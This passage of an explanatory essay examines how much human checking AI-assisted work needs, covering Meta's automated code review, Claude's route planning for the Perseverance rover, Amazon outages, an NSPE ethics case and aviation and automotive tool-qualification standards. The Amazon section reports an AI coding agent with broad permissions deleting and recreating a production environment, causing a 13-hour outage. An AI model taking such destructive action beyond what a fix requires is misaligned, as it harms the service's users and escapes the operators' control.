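The evidence for loosening the threshold is weaker still. Meta relaxed it from the safest 25 percent of changes to the safest 50 percent, and the approval rate reached 60.31 percent. The paper doesn't give the earlier rate, so the size of the increase is unknown. It also gives only one pair of safety figures for the whole period, which could hide an increase in incidents after Meta loosened the threshold. Other rules and models may also have changed at about the same time.

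### An experiment on the riskiest changes

*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, reports a five-week randomised trial at Meta on the riskiest 5 percent of code changes. The researchers randomly gave about half of the 15,794 changes an additional reviewer, chosen for recent work with the author and the code. Authors who tried to land such a change without a suitable expert's approval saw a warning that they could bypass by giving a reason.

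The extra attention led authors to abandon 13 percent more changes, and 9.56 percent more changes had a final version below the high-risk threshold. Reviewers left about 6 percent more comments. The time from publishing a change to landing it rose by only 0.45 percent.

Random assignment makes this trial better evidence than the RADAR comparison, but only about how authors and reviewers behaved, because it did not measure incidents. A lower score also doesn't prove that a change is safer. Authors could clear the warning by reworking the code until its score fell, and some edits might improve the score more than they improve the code.

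Authors could also clear the warning without an expert's approval by adding a safe way to roll back the change, such as a switch that turns off the new feature. In the expected-loss rule, the switch reduces L, while an expert raises d.

### A reduction of "over 330%"

According to Adams and colleagues, RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%" compared with human review. This can't be a literal percentage reduction, because a reduction of 100 percent would already bring the time to zero.

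Engineering Enablement's *what are code reviews even for* interprets the figure as 3.3 times faster. If a change reviewed by a person takes 10 hours to close, RADAR would then close it in about 3, a reduction of 70 percent. The figure could also mean that human review takes 330 percent longer than RADAR, or 4.3 times as long. RADAR would then need about 2.3 hours, a reduction of 77 percent. The gain is large in either case. Adams and colleagues also report that the median time that changes spent waiting for and undergoing review fell by 35 percent, a figure that can be taken literally.

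Neither figure shows how long the same change would have taken with a human reviewer. RADAR handles simpler changes, and a colleague would probably have approved many of them quickly too.

### More incidents across the company

A low incident rate for RADAR's changes doesn't mean Meta as a whole had fewer incidents. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on internal documents, describes a failed attempt to reorganise the company around AI agents. Cornelißen (2026), in *220 Prozent mehr Code, 36 Prozent mehr Features*, lists four of the internal figures behind that investigation.

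| | Change from the previous year |
|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | +220% |
| Changes that reached users as new or improved features | +36% |
| Major technical and security incidents | +40% |
| Staff time spent fixing those incidents | +70% |

If these figures cover the same systems, the number of incidents per code change fell by more than half (1.40 ÷ 3.20 = 0.44), but total incidents rose by 40 percent because the number of changes more than tripled. A team that watches only its error rate per change would see an improvement while its users had more failures. The average incident also took about 21 percent more staff time to fix (1.70 ÷ 1.40). Perhaps code that nobody had studied closely was harder to repair, or the incidents were worse.

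The figures don't link the additional incidents to RADAR, or even to AI-written code. They are a reason to track the total number of incidents and the time they take, as well as the incident rate. They also suggest that much of the extra code did little for users, and that writing fewer changes may be the easiest way to shorten a review queue.

Human review has benefits that these numbers don't measure. As Engineering Enablement points out, only 14 percent of the review comments in a Microsoft study concerned defects, and developers also use reviews to learn from each other and to find out what colleagues are building. Adams and colleagues think Meta loses little of this for now, because the changes RADAR handles are mostly routine, but they expect that this may change as it takes on more. A team that automates its reviews may later have fewer people who understand the code well enough to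 review difficult changes, much as Bainbridge's plant operators lost the skills they needed in an emergency.

### What Claude planned on Mars

A radio signal takes roughly 4 to 24 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where the planets are (Buntz, 2026, *NASA tests AI route planning for Perseverance rover drives on Mars*), so nobody on Earth can steer or stop a rover in real time. For 28 years, human planners have instead studied the terrain, marked a route as a series of waypoints and sent it to the rover. Waypoints are fixed locations, usually no more than 100 metres apart, where the rover takes up new instructions.

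The planners left this job to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, for two drives by the Perseverance rover. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the rover drove 210 metres on 8 December 2025 and 246 metres on 10 December, along the rim of Jezero Crater.

Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how JPL's engineers first gave Claude data and lessons from years of driving the rover. Claude then used orbital photographs and slope data to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples. It built a route from ten-metre segments, critiqued it and revised the waypoints. It also wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which was developed for an earlier pair of Mars rovers.

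### What the engineers changed, and what they simulated

The engineers found that the plans needed only minor changes. In one place, the route ran through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on either side. The rover's own cameras showed the ripples more clearly than the orbital images did, so the engineers divided that part of the route more precisely than Claude had.

Claude had not seen the ground-level pictures. NASA JPL's announcement is misleading on this point because it says the AI used the same imagery and data as human planners. Claude had already reviewed its own route, but more review could not have revealed details missing from its images.

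The announcement also says that the AI created the route "without the input of human route planners". That is not true of the route that went to Mars, though it may be true of the drafts if one ignores the years of driving experience that the engineers supplied.

Before sending the commands, JPL ran them through its digital twin, a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables (data a spacecraft reports about its own condition). JPL says it did this to make sure the commands were fully compatible with the rover's flight software. According to Anthropic, the simulation also checked the rover's projected positions and predicted hazards along the way.

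The number of variables doesn't measure what share of errors the simulation would catch. If a patch of soft sand is missing from the simulated terrain, the virtual rover will drive across that spot without trouble, however many variables the engineers check. JPL therefore needed both the simulation and the review of ground-level pictures, because they covered different kinds of error.

Perseverance also had some protection from its own navigation system, AutoNav, which maps hazards and steers around them between waypoints. NASA JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance's AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows the rover continually comparing possible paths during the second drive. AutoNav detects the ground only from the rover's position and can't plan far ahead, so it can avoid a boulder more easily than a bad route.

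In NASA's published map of the second drive, the planned and actual routes match very closely. This shows that the rover could follow the plan, but not how Claude's unedited route would have gone, because engineers had corrected it and AutoNav was steering. Even if the drives succeeded entirely because of the plans, two successes in a row would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 78 percent. Anthropic and JPL both have an interest in presenting the drives as a success, and neither account gives the number of waypoints the engineers moved or the time they spent on the review.

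### Why it made sense to check everything

A driving error on Mars can be permanent, because no one can tow a stranded rover and there is no spare nearby to carry on its work. In 2009, the rover Spirit got stuck in soft sand, and Astronomy's *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain* recounts how engineers spent months trying to free it before it lost power.

Under the expected-loss rule, even slight doubt about a plan justifies a check at these stakes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that losing the rover would cost $1 billion, that reviewing and simulating a plan costs $3,000 in engineers' time, and that the check catches 70 percent of the errors that would strand the rover. The check is worth doing if the chance of such an error is above $3,000 ÷ (0.7 × $1 billion), or about one in 233,000.

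JPL could not have relied on a track record to justify skipping the check. Showing that the chance of a fatal error was low enough would require about 700,000 drives in a row without one, or nearly 2,000 years at one drive a day. Running many simulated drives might supply some of the evidence, but only about hazards that the simulator includes.

The check also took little effort compared with what was at stake, because JPL already had the simulator and used it every day. Building one for two drives might have taken more work than the AI tool could save. Engineers also already knew how to judge a route, so Claude's plans could go through the same process as a human planner's.

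The engineers estimate that using Claude will halve the time needed to plan a route. JPL kept its checks, so any saving would come from drafting the route. The estimate is a forecast, and experienced people in the METR trial badly misjudged how much time an AI tool saved them. Still, planning a route by hand is slow, and reviewing a finished one could well be quicker.

AI planning does not seem to have become routine since then. In October 2026, Perseverance broke the record for the longest distance driven on another world, with a total of 45.22 kilometres. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) credits AutoNav, which the rover has used for more than 90 percent of that distance, and still says that planners on Earth choose the waypoints. The two drives Claude planned make up about 1 percent of the total.

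### Volume, reversibility and the cost of checking

| | RADAR at Meta | AI-planned drives at JPL |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | Up to 25,000 changes a day | Two drives |
| Reversibility | Engineers can usually undo a change | A stranded rover may be lost for good |
| Cost of a full check | Human reviewers' time, already in short supply | Engineers' review and an existing simulator |
| Evidence about past errors | Hundreds of thousands of changes | Almost none for AI-planned routes |

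Human review of 25,000 changes a day at Meta, at ten minutes each, would take about 4,200 hours and occupy more than 500 people full time. At JPL, one team could study two plans closely without holding up thousands of others.

Whether a review is worth its cost depends mostly on what it prevents. Suppose a change that has passed RADAR's gates has a one-in-50,000 chance of causing an incident, and a ten-minute review that costs $25 would prevent half of those incidents. The review would pay for itself only if the average incident cost more than $2.5 million. If the chance of an incident were one in 1,000, the break-even cost would fall to $50,000. If the gates separate risky changes from safe ones well, human review is therefore worth much more on the changes that RADAR rejects.

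The remaining errors are easier for Meta to accept because engineers can roll back faulty code. The company releases new code in stages and monitors the results, so a faulty change can show up while it affects few users. A rollback may not undo a leak of private data or the deletion of records. For changes that risk either, Meta's position is closer to JPL's, and a low chance of an incident is a weaker reason to skip the review.

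An organisation that lands more changes can also learn more from its mistakes. Meta had enough past incidents to train a risk model, and it can spot a runbook that starts to cause problems. A team that lands 50 changes a week would land only about 430 in 60 days. Even if none of them caused an incident, the team's true incident rate could be as high as 0.7 percent, and it would have no failures to learn from when judging which changes are risky.

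Adams and colleagues warn that their results may not apply where changes are larger, tests are less reliable or releases are less gradual. A threshold such as "the safest 50 percent" would be of little use to a smaller company without a score that has been shown to distinguish safe changes from risky ones. The company could more easily copy the approval of predictable codemods, where a person checks the program once and the edits don't vary.

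## Case reports: Amazon's outages and an engineer's AI-drafted plans

Before anything went wrong, Meta and JPL decided how much checking to do. Amazon faced that question after a series of outages, some of which journalists linked to AI tools. The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) addressed it in an ethics opinion about an engineer whose AI-drafted plans lacked required safety features.

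### An AI agent with too much access

In mid-December 2025, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) tool that customers use to track their cloud spending was interrupted for 13 hours in mainland China. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make certain changes, and its solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper first reported this in February, and GeekWire says the account came from four people familiar with the matter. A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let an AI agent resolve problems without human intervention, and called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

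Amazon replied in a public statement that the cause was user error, not AI. Someone had misconfigured a role (a set of access permissions), and Amazon said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions, and no customers contacted the company about it. Amazon nevertheless added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to its live production systems. The Stack pointed out that Amazon didn't specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

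The permissions and the agent's action could both have been causes. Kiro could not have deleted the environment with narrower permissions, and the broad permissions would have done no harm that day if Kiro had made a smaller repair. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, but a person might not have deleted the environment.

Narrow permissions limit the damage from an error, whether a person or an AI tool makes it, while peer review catches some errors before they do any. Employees told the newspaper that the engineers had gone ahead without a second person's approval, which such changes normally require, so both protections seem to have been missing.

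The Financial Times also reported a second AWS incident involving AI. Amazon called that claim "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, outside AWS. Anyone who read only the public statement could easily have concluded that there was no second event.

### Six hours without a checkout

On 5 March 2026, Amazon's retail website and app failed for nearly six hours. Customers could not complete purchases, see prices or open their account details. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, reports that more than 22,000 users complained to the tracking site Downdetector, and that Amazon blamed "a software code deployment". Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that the outage was one of four high-severity incidents on the retail site in one week.

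Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, asked staff to attend a normally optional weekly operations meeting on 10 March. The Financial Times obtained a briefing note for the meeting, which described a "trend of incidents" in recent months with a "high blast radius", meaning that each failure affected a large part of the system. The note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors, along with new uses of AI whose safeguards were "not yet fully established". Treadwell also wrote that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Roytburg adds that the Financial Times saw both versions of the document and reported that the reference to AI-assisted changes was removed before the meeting.

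Amazon disputed much of this in a second statement. It said that the meeting was routine, that only one of the incidents discussed involved AI tools, and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said its systems had let the engineer's error spread further than they should have. It also said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools were false, and that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

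The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The briefing note covered several months, whereas Amazon's statement covered about a week of outages. AI-assisted changes also include more than AI-written code, because an engineer who follows an AI tool's advice may write every line herself. Amazon's claim that the incident's cause was "unrelated to AI" is harder to accept. The engineer acted on a wrong output, which is overreliance, even if better safeguards would have contained the damage.

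Treadwell may have proposed a sign-off rule that Amazon never adopted, or one that applied only to certain teams, but the public evidence doesn't settle it. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, a commentary for business leaders, nevertheless presents senior review of AI-assisted changes as something Amazon introduced. A firm might therefore adopt the rule to follow Amazon's example, even though Amazon may not use it.

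### Why the outages give no failure rate

To judge whether one AI-related incident out of four is a lot or a little, we need to know what share of all changes involved AI. Suppose that share was 60 percent and AI-assisted changes were as safe as the rest. On average, 2.4 of every four incidents would then involve AI, and there would be an 18 percent chance of seeing one or none. A count of one in four is therefore consistent with AI-assisted changes being safer than others, equally safe or, if the share was small, more dangerous.

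News reports also leave out the changes that caused no trouble and the errors that reviewers caught. A 13-hour interruption to a cost calculator would probably have attracted little attention if an AI agent had not been involved. The people who describe such incidents have their own interests. Amazon sells AI agents, and some of the employees who spoke to the newspaper worked in units that had lost staff.

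Job cuts are another possible cause. Several engineers told the Financial Times that the cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents to deal with each day. Amazon disputes this. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter that is often critical of the company, argues that mandatory peer review depends on the people Amazon has been laying off. Whatever caused the outages, a review requirement gives the remaining engineers more work, and if they have no time for it, they may approve changes they have barely read.

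### What should trigger a sign-off?

The reported rule depends on whether AI helped with a change and how senior its author is. These facts help predict how likely the change is to be wrong, but not how much damage it could do. The table uses made-up figures to compare three changes, assuming that a senior engineer's review costs $150 and catches 70 percent of errors.

| Change | Chance of error | Loss if it escapes | Loss a review prevents | Worth $150? | Needs sign-off under the reported rule? |
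|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior engineer with AI, text on a staff page | 5% | $500 | $17.50 | No | Yes |
| Junior engineer with AI, checkout code | 5% | $1 million | $35,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Senior engineer without AI, checkout code | 1% | $1 million | $7,000 | Yes | No |

The rule requires an unnecessary review of the first change but doesn't require one for the third, which needs it. In this example, the chance of error varies by a factor of five and the possible loss by a factor of 2,000. Real figures will differ, but in a company that runs both staff pages and a global checkout, the possible loss is likely to vary far more than the chance of error.

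AI use is also hard to define. The engineer who relied on the outdated wiki may have left no sign of AI in the code, so a rule for AI-written code would have missed that incident. A rule for any AI assistance would cover nearly everything at a company like Microsoft, where almost every engineer uses AI, and would give people short of time a reason not to mention the tool.

A junior engineer may be less able to recognise bad advice, but senior engineers often have wider access and can do more damage with one command. Reviewers may also be too generous about their work, as in the Microsoft experiment. The reviewer's seniority is a better reason for the rule, because someone who has worked on the checkout for years may know that a small change to a shared file also affects prices.

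Senior engineers' time is better used if they sign off on changes that could do serious damage, rather than on every change that involves AI. Suppose 20 junior and mid-level engineers each make five changes a week, and 90 of those 100 changes involve AI. Reviewing each of the 90 for half an hour would take 45 hours a week. If only ten of the 100 could cause a serious outage, senior engineers could spend two hours on each of those ten, for a total of 20 hours.

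Amazon seems to have taken this approach elsewhere. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes a temporary programme, reported from internal documents, that added "controlled friction" to changes in about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, such as ordering and payments. The peer review that Amazon confirmed after the December interruption also depends on access to live systems rather than on AI use or seniority. Meta's risk scores, by comparison, mostly reflect how likely an incident is.

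A change to a minor system can unexpectedly bring down an important one that depends on it, so a list of critical systems has to include whatever they rely on. The list will also go out of date, as the wiki did.

Whether an engineer used AI still affects what the reviewer should check. If a change is based on an AI tool's advice, the reviewer can ask which document the advice came from and when it was last updated. An outdated document could mislead every engineer who asks the tool the same question, so correcting it may prevent more errors than reviewing each change. Amazon updated its internal guidance after the incident.

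An October memo, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), describes a similar choice about how Amazon judges its engineers. Amazon's senior engineers debated how much a revised job description should focus on AI, and decided to focus on results for customers, the business and teams. Terkowitz calls measures such as AI usage and the number of code changes deeply flawed, but adds that they have correlated well with the results that matter. Terkowitz also concedes that long-term results arrive late and are hard to separate from other trends, which is a good reason not to wait for outages before deciding which changes need a second person.

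### A careful report and a cursory look at the plans

NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, Case 24-2 of its Board of Ethical Review, describes an environmental engineer, Engineer A, who checked the wrong document more carefully. Client W had hired Engineer A to write a report on a newly recognised contaminant, including an analysis of groundwater data, and to design changes to groundwater infrastructure at the same site.

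Engineer A had strong technical skills but was less confident as a writer, and the mentor who used to review their drafts had just retired. Engineer A used AI software to write a first draft of the report and AI-assisted drafting tools to prepare the plans and specifications. The drafting tools were new to the market, and Engineer A was unfamiliar with them.

| | Report | Plans and specifications |
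|---|---|---|
| Engineer A's review | Checked key facts against journal articles and searched for copied wording | Looked over the plans briefly and adjusted some elements for the site |
| What Client W found | Satisfactory apart from minor edits, but it read as if two people had written it | Misaligned dimensions and missing safety features that local regulations required |

The plans needed a closer check than the report because an error in them could have hurt people. Engineer A may have checked the report more carefully because writing was their weak point and they trusted their own judgment of the design. But listing the local requirements before opening the plans would have been more likely than a brief look to reveal the missing safety features.

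The board reached three conclusions. First, it found the use of AI for the report partly ethical and partly unethical. Engineer A was competent and had checked the text thoroughly, but had put the client's private information into the software without permission and had not documented the technical sources. Checking for errors could not fix the breach of confidentiality, so even a correct report can involve misconduct.

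The board reasoned that entering the information into an "open-source interface" was equivalent to making it public. That is too broad as a general rule, because where the data goes matters more than whether the code is open. Anyone can inspect the code of open-source software, but an engineer can often run the software on an office computer without sending data anywhere. A closed commercial service, on the other hand, may store everything a user types.

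Second, the board found that using AI to draft the plans was not unethical in itself, but that Engineer A acted unethically by failing to maintain responsible charge, a licensed engineer's duty to direct and control the work they seal. A seal is a stamp showing that the engineer has taken responsibility for a document.

Third, the board concluded that Engineer A had no professional or ethical obligation to tell the client about the AI tools unless the contract required it. It compared them to other design software, but advised engineers to consider disclosure when AI plays a significant role. This is somewhat inconsistent with the board's discussion, where it wrote that AI had fundamentally shaped both documents and that this warranted disclosure under the code's rule on giving credit. An engineer can avoid the dispute by disclosing significant AI use in one sentence, which may also prompt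 the client to check the work more closely.

The reasoning in Case 24-2 is useful, but the case is weak evidence about what happens in engineering offices. The opinion presents a short set of facts chosen to raise ethical questions, and the reader can't question Engineer A or inspect the plans. The opinion doesn't show how often AI drafting tools leave out safety features or how often engineers miss the omission. Also, when the board judged the review, it already knew that the plans contained errors. If the tool had happened to produce correct plans, the same brief review would have been just as inadequate, but the client would have had no reason to complain.

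### Is a review at the end enough?

NSPE's definition of responsible charge makes it hard for an engineer to approve AI-drafted work. The engineer must be actively engaged from conception to completion, and must personally make the engineering decisions or supervise and control the people who make them. Reviewing someone else's finished drawings without having been involved in the design doesn't count. Yet engineers often use AI in much this way, giving a tool the requirements and reviewing the complete draft it produces minutes later.

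The board did not apply its definition strictly to Engineer A. On a strict reading, even a perfect review of such a draft at the end would not be enough. For both the report and the plans, Engineer A entered the client's information, received a draft and then reviewed it, but the board found that only the report had remained under Engineer A's direction and control. Engineer A had also refined the report with a few further prompts, and a report contains fewer design decisions than a set of plans. Still, the board's explanation relied mainly on how thorough each review was.

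The board's advice for future work is closer to the definition. It compared an AI tool to an engineering intern and said the engineer should set guidelines and constraints for the solution, challenge the recommendations and understand the results before accepting them. The comparison has limits, because an intern can usually explain why they put a valve in a certain place, whereas an AI tool may give a convincing reason that had nothing to do with its choice.

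The floor beam shows where the limit of responsible charge might lie. Suppose an engineer decides where the columns go, what load the floor must carry, how the beams rest on their supports and how far they may sag, then has an AI tool size the beams. She seems to be in responsible charge because she made the main decisions and can check the sizes by calculation, even though the tool did most of the arithmetic and she checked it afterwards.

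Now suppose the engineer uploads the architect's drawings and receives a full set of structural plans. The tool has chosen where the columns go and how the building resists wind. She could check every beam, find no errors and never consider whether a different arrangement would be safer. To take charge of the design, she would have to reconsider those choices and be willing to throw out the plans, which is much harder once they look finished.

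Early involvement also has a practical benefit, because an engineer who has worked through the requirements herself is better placed to notice a missing one. But she may overlook her own mistakes, so where a failure could kill someone, a second engineer who took no part in the design can provide a more independent check. That review is valuable because it comes after the design work, but it can't replace the first engineer's responsible charge.

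### What licensing boards ask for

Some US state licensing boards have begun to explain what responsible charge requires when an engineer uses AI. In July 2025, the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors approved its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Under these guidelines, engineers should be directly involved in reviewing both the work in progress and the final product. They should use only data they have verified, and should not use AI for projects outside their established competence. They should also keep records of the data they gave the tool, its outputs, their calculations and how they validated the results.

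If an AI agent works for a day without stopping, the engineer has little chance to review its work before it finishes. To follow the North Carolina guidelines, she could have it stop at set points, for example after choosing a structural layout and again after working out the loads. These stops would slow the agent down, but rejecting a layout wastes less work if the agent hasn't yet designed 200 connections for it.

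The board also expects engineers to be able to reproduce the output without AI. This is easy for a beam. For a tall building, an engineer could use conventional analysis software, which the guidelines don't rule out. The requirement is harder to apply when an AI tool has compared thousands of possible layouts, because the engineer may be able to confirm that the chosen layout is safe but not to repeat the search. The sensible reading is that she must be able to reproduce the engineering result, not the exact steps the tool took to reach it.

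An engineer can be able to reproduce a result without doing so every time. The guidelines leave room for judgement about which results to recalculate, but engineers who never recalculate any may gradually lose the ability.

Before it issued the AI guidelines, North Carolina had widened its rule on responsible charge, effective May 2024. Eben, in *Rules regulating how Professional Engineers exercise “Responsible charge” have changed*, explains that licensed engineers there could previously exercise responsible charge only over employees. The change wasn't about AI, but it shows that the limits of responsible charge can change with working arrangements.

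The National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the licensing boards, adopted a position statement on AI in 2025. It tells licensed professionals to confirm the accuracy of AI outputs with independent checks before using them, and to document the methods, data sources and assumptions. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), from the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors, shared the statement with the state's engineers in January because the board had seen a national increase in AI-generated plans and technical analyses. The board said it had not adopted the statement as law or as a rule.

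An independent check would have tested Engineer A's plans better than a quick look. But neither the NCEES statement nor the North Carolina guidelines specify how much more checking a dam needs than a garden wall. An engineer could run one simple calculation on either structure and claim to have checked it independently. Boards can discipline engineers who check too little, but a more detailed rule would help engineers before they seal the plans. Written records would also help, because they let someone else judge whether the check was adequate. It matters whether a named person can explain the evidence and answer for it, as the surveyed code reviewers also seemed to recognise.

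Professional bodies are still developing newer guidance. PEGNL, which regulates engineers and geoscientists in Newfoundland and Labrador, supports "responsible, transparent, and confident use" of AI in its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), which includes examples of appropriate and inappropriate use. In the United States, a June 2026 article in NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* asked how boards can evaluate AI-assisted work without lowering the standard of public safety. According to Building Enclosure, the national council of architects' licensing boards also plans to reassess what "responsible control", the architects' counterpart to responsible charge, requires of someone who uses AI.

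## How safety standards match checking to consequence

Safety standards for aircraft and cars are much more specific than the licensing boards about how much checking a job needs. Engineers first decide how much harm a failure could cause, and the answer determines which checks the work needs, who may do them and what evidence to keep. The standards also cover the tools engineers use. These rules were written with compilers and code generators in mind, but they also apply to AI tools.

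### Five levels of aircraft software

DO-178C is the main standard for software on civil aircraft. RTCA, an American standards organisation, and its European counterpart EUROCAE completed it in 2011. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, accepts it as one way, but not the only way, to show that software meets airworthiness rules (*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )*, 2017).

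Before programming starts, a separate safety assessment assigns the software a level from A to E, based on the worst effect its failure could have. The level determines how many objectives the developer must meet, such as showing that the requirements are accurate and consistent. The figures below come from *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025).

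| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, loss of the aircraft | 71 | Each condition's separate effect on a decision |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, or physical distress | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 26 | No set share of the code |
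| E | No effect on safety | 0 | Nothing |

Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but the objectives also become harder to meet. At the higher levels, more of them require independence, which means that someone other than the person who wrote an item must verify it. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA report that reconstructs the reasoning behind DO-178C, makes independence a separate part of the argument at Levels B and A.

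The tests have to be more thorough too. Suppose a program should open an aircraft's thrust reversers, which slow it after landing, only if the wheels are on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever, but an AI tool writes "or" instead of "and".

| Wheels on the ground | Lever pulled | Correct program | Faulty program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Opens | Opens |
| No | No | Stays shut | Stays shut |
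| No | Yes | Stays shut | Opens |
| Yes | No | Stays shut | Opens |

Testing only the top row runs every statement, which is enough coverage for Level C. Adding the next row produces both outcomes of the decision, as Level B requires, but the faulty program still passes. Level A requires tests to show that each condition can change the result by itself, so the team has to try the bottom two rows and will see the reversers open in flight. A Level C team might well find the mistake anyway, because the coverage rule is only a minimum and the team also has to test the program against its requirements.

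The level doesn't depend on who wrote the code or whether AI helped, unlike the sign-off rule that the Financial Times reported at Amazon. It also doesn't depend on how likely an error is, which the expected-loss rule includes. Leaving out likelihood makes sense for the most dangerous software, because testing can't show that its failure rate is low enough.

The scheme has weaknesses that matter to anyone copying it. Holloway and Graydon point out that it relies on the safety assessment to set the right level. If software that could destroy an aircraft gets Level D by mistake, the team is more likely to introduce critical errors and miss them. DO-178C also takes the aircraft designers' requirements as given, so a team can follow it perfectly and still build software that does the wrong thing.

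According to Holloway and Graydon, people generally agreed that nearly all the objectives were needed but rarely agreed on why, and agreed even less on why an objective belonged to a particular level. The number of objectives at each level, such as the 62 at Level C, therefore reflects long experience and negotiation rather than a calculation. An ordinary engineering team has good reason to borrow the idea of levels, but less reason to think any particular list of checks is the best one.

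### When a tool needs qualification

Tool qualification is the evidence that a safety standard requires before engineers may use a tool's output without a full separate check. For aircraft software, the rules are in DO-178C and a companion document, DO-330. A tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates a step that the standard requires and nobody verifies the tool's output, according to *FTP1055 Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), an educational paper from the Forum for Aeronautical Software, a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE.

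A simple tool may therefore need qualification when a more powerful one doesn't. A compiler turns source code into instructions that a computer can run, and a bug in it could put a fatal error into an aircraft. Aviation projects typically don't qualify their compilers, because the team tests the finished program and would see the bug's effects. A small program that checks whether code follows the project's style rules can't add an error to the aircraft, but it needs qualification if the team stops checking those rules by hand.

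How much evidence a tool needs depends on the software's level and on which of three criteria the tool meets. LDRA, which sells testing tools, gives the wording of the criteria in its *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing v2.0*, and the FAA's circular gives the matching tool qualification levels (TQLs).

| Criterion | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The output becomes part of the aircraft's software, so the tool could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
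| 2. The tool could miss an error, and the team uses its result to cut other work as well | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3. The tool could miss an error in what it checks | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Criteria 2 and 3 differ in what the team does with the tool's result. Suppose a tool looks for places where a program could divide by zero. It meets criterion 3 if the team relies on it only to avoid searching for those places by hand, and criterion 2 if the team also drops some tests of how the program handles bad input. Pothon (2013) explains in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* that criterion 2 is treated more strictly at Levels A and B because DO-178C depends on several layers of checking, and the team has removed one.

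TQL-1 has 76 objectives and TQL-5 has 14. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, most tools are TQL-5, which requires no evidence about how the developer built the tool. The user only has to define what the tool must do and show that the tool does it.

An AI reviewer that replaces a human code reviewer would meet at least criterion 3. The fourteen objectives would require the team to define which errors the reviewer must find and then show that it finds them. The best AI reviewer in the Django experiment accepted 45 percent of the wrong changes, so a similar reviewer would struggle to meet any useful definition of what it must find.

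### Tool confidence in road vehicles

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics and software in road vehicles, reaches a similar result by a different method. Engineers first decide whether an error in the tool could introduce a safety fault into the vehicle or let one go undetected (tool impact, or TI). They then judge how confident they are that their process would prevent or catch the error (tool error detection, or TD). Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues describe the method in their paper *ISO 26262*, and Validas' *What Is Tool Classification?* explains how the two answers combine into a tool confidence level (TCL).

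| Could a tool error affect safety? | Confidence in preventing or catching it | Tool confidence level | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (TI1) | Any | TCL1 | Not needed |
| Yes (TI2) | High (TD1) | TCL1 | Not needed |
| Yes (TI2) | Medium (TD2) | TCL2 | Needed |
| Yes (TI2) | Lower, or unknown (TD3) | TCL3 | Needed, with the most rigour |

The name is confusing because TCL3 applies to the tools that most need further evidence. For TCL2 and TCL3, the standard lists four qualification methods, including a documented record of past use and dedicated tests of the tool. itemis' *Tool Qualification* explains that the standard recommends different methods depending on how dangerous a failure of the vehicle function would be.

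The method lets engineers either prove that a tool is good or get better at catching its mistakes. Slotosch and colleagues applied it to 37 tools used in one automotive project. At first, 11 of them needed qualification. After the team added more checks, only one did. Most of these checks took little effort. One, for example, was reading a log to confirm that the compiler had run with the right settings. Most of the researchers worked for Validas, which makes software for this kind of analysis, and they did not count the time that the new checks would take on later projects. The result is still believable, because a simple check can often catch a complicated tool's mistake.

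In one of their examples, the same compiler builds both a product and its test program. A test will probably reveal a compiler bug that damages the product's code, but a bug that damages the test program could hide a fault in the product. An AI tool that writes both the code and its tests creates the same problem.

IEC 61508, a more general safety standard for electrical and electronic systems, sorts software tools into three classes. T1 tools, such as text editors, produce nothing that contributes to the final program. T2 tools test or verify the program and could miss an error. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce output that contributes to the program, so they could insert an error. Slotosch and colleagues note that IEC 61508 classifies each tool in isolation, so a team can't avoid qualifying a T3 tool by adding checks elsewhere.

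### One AI code generator in two workflows

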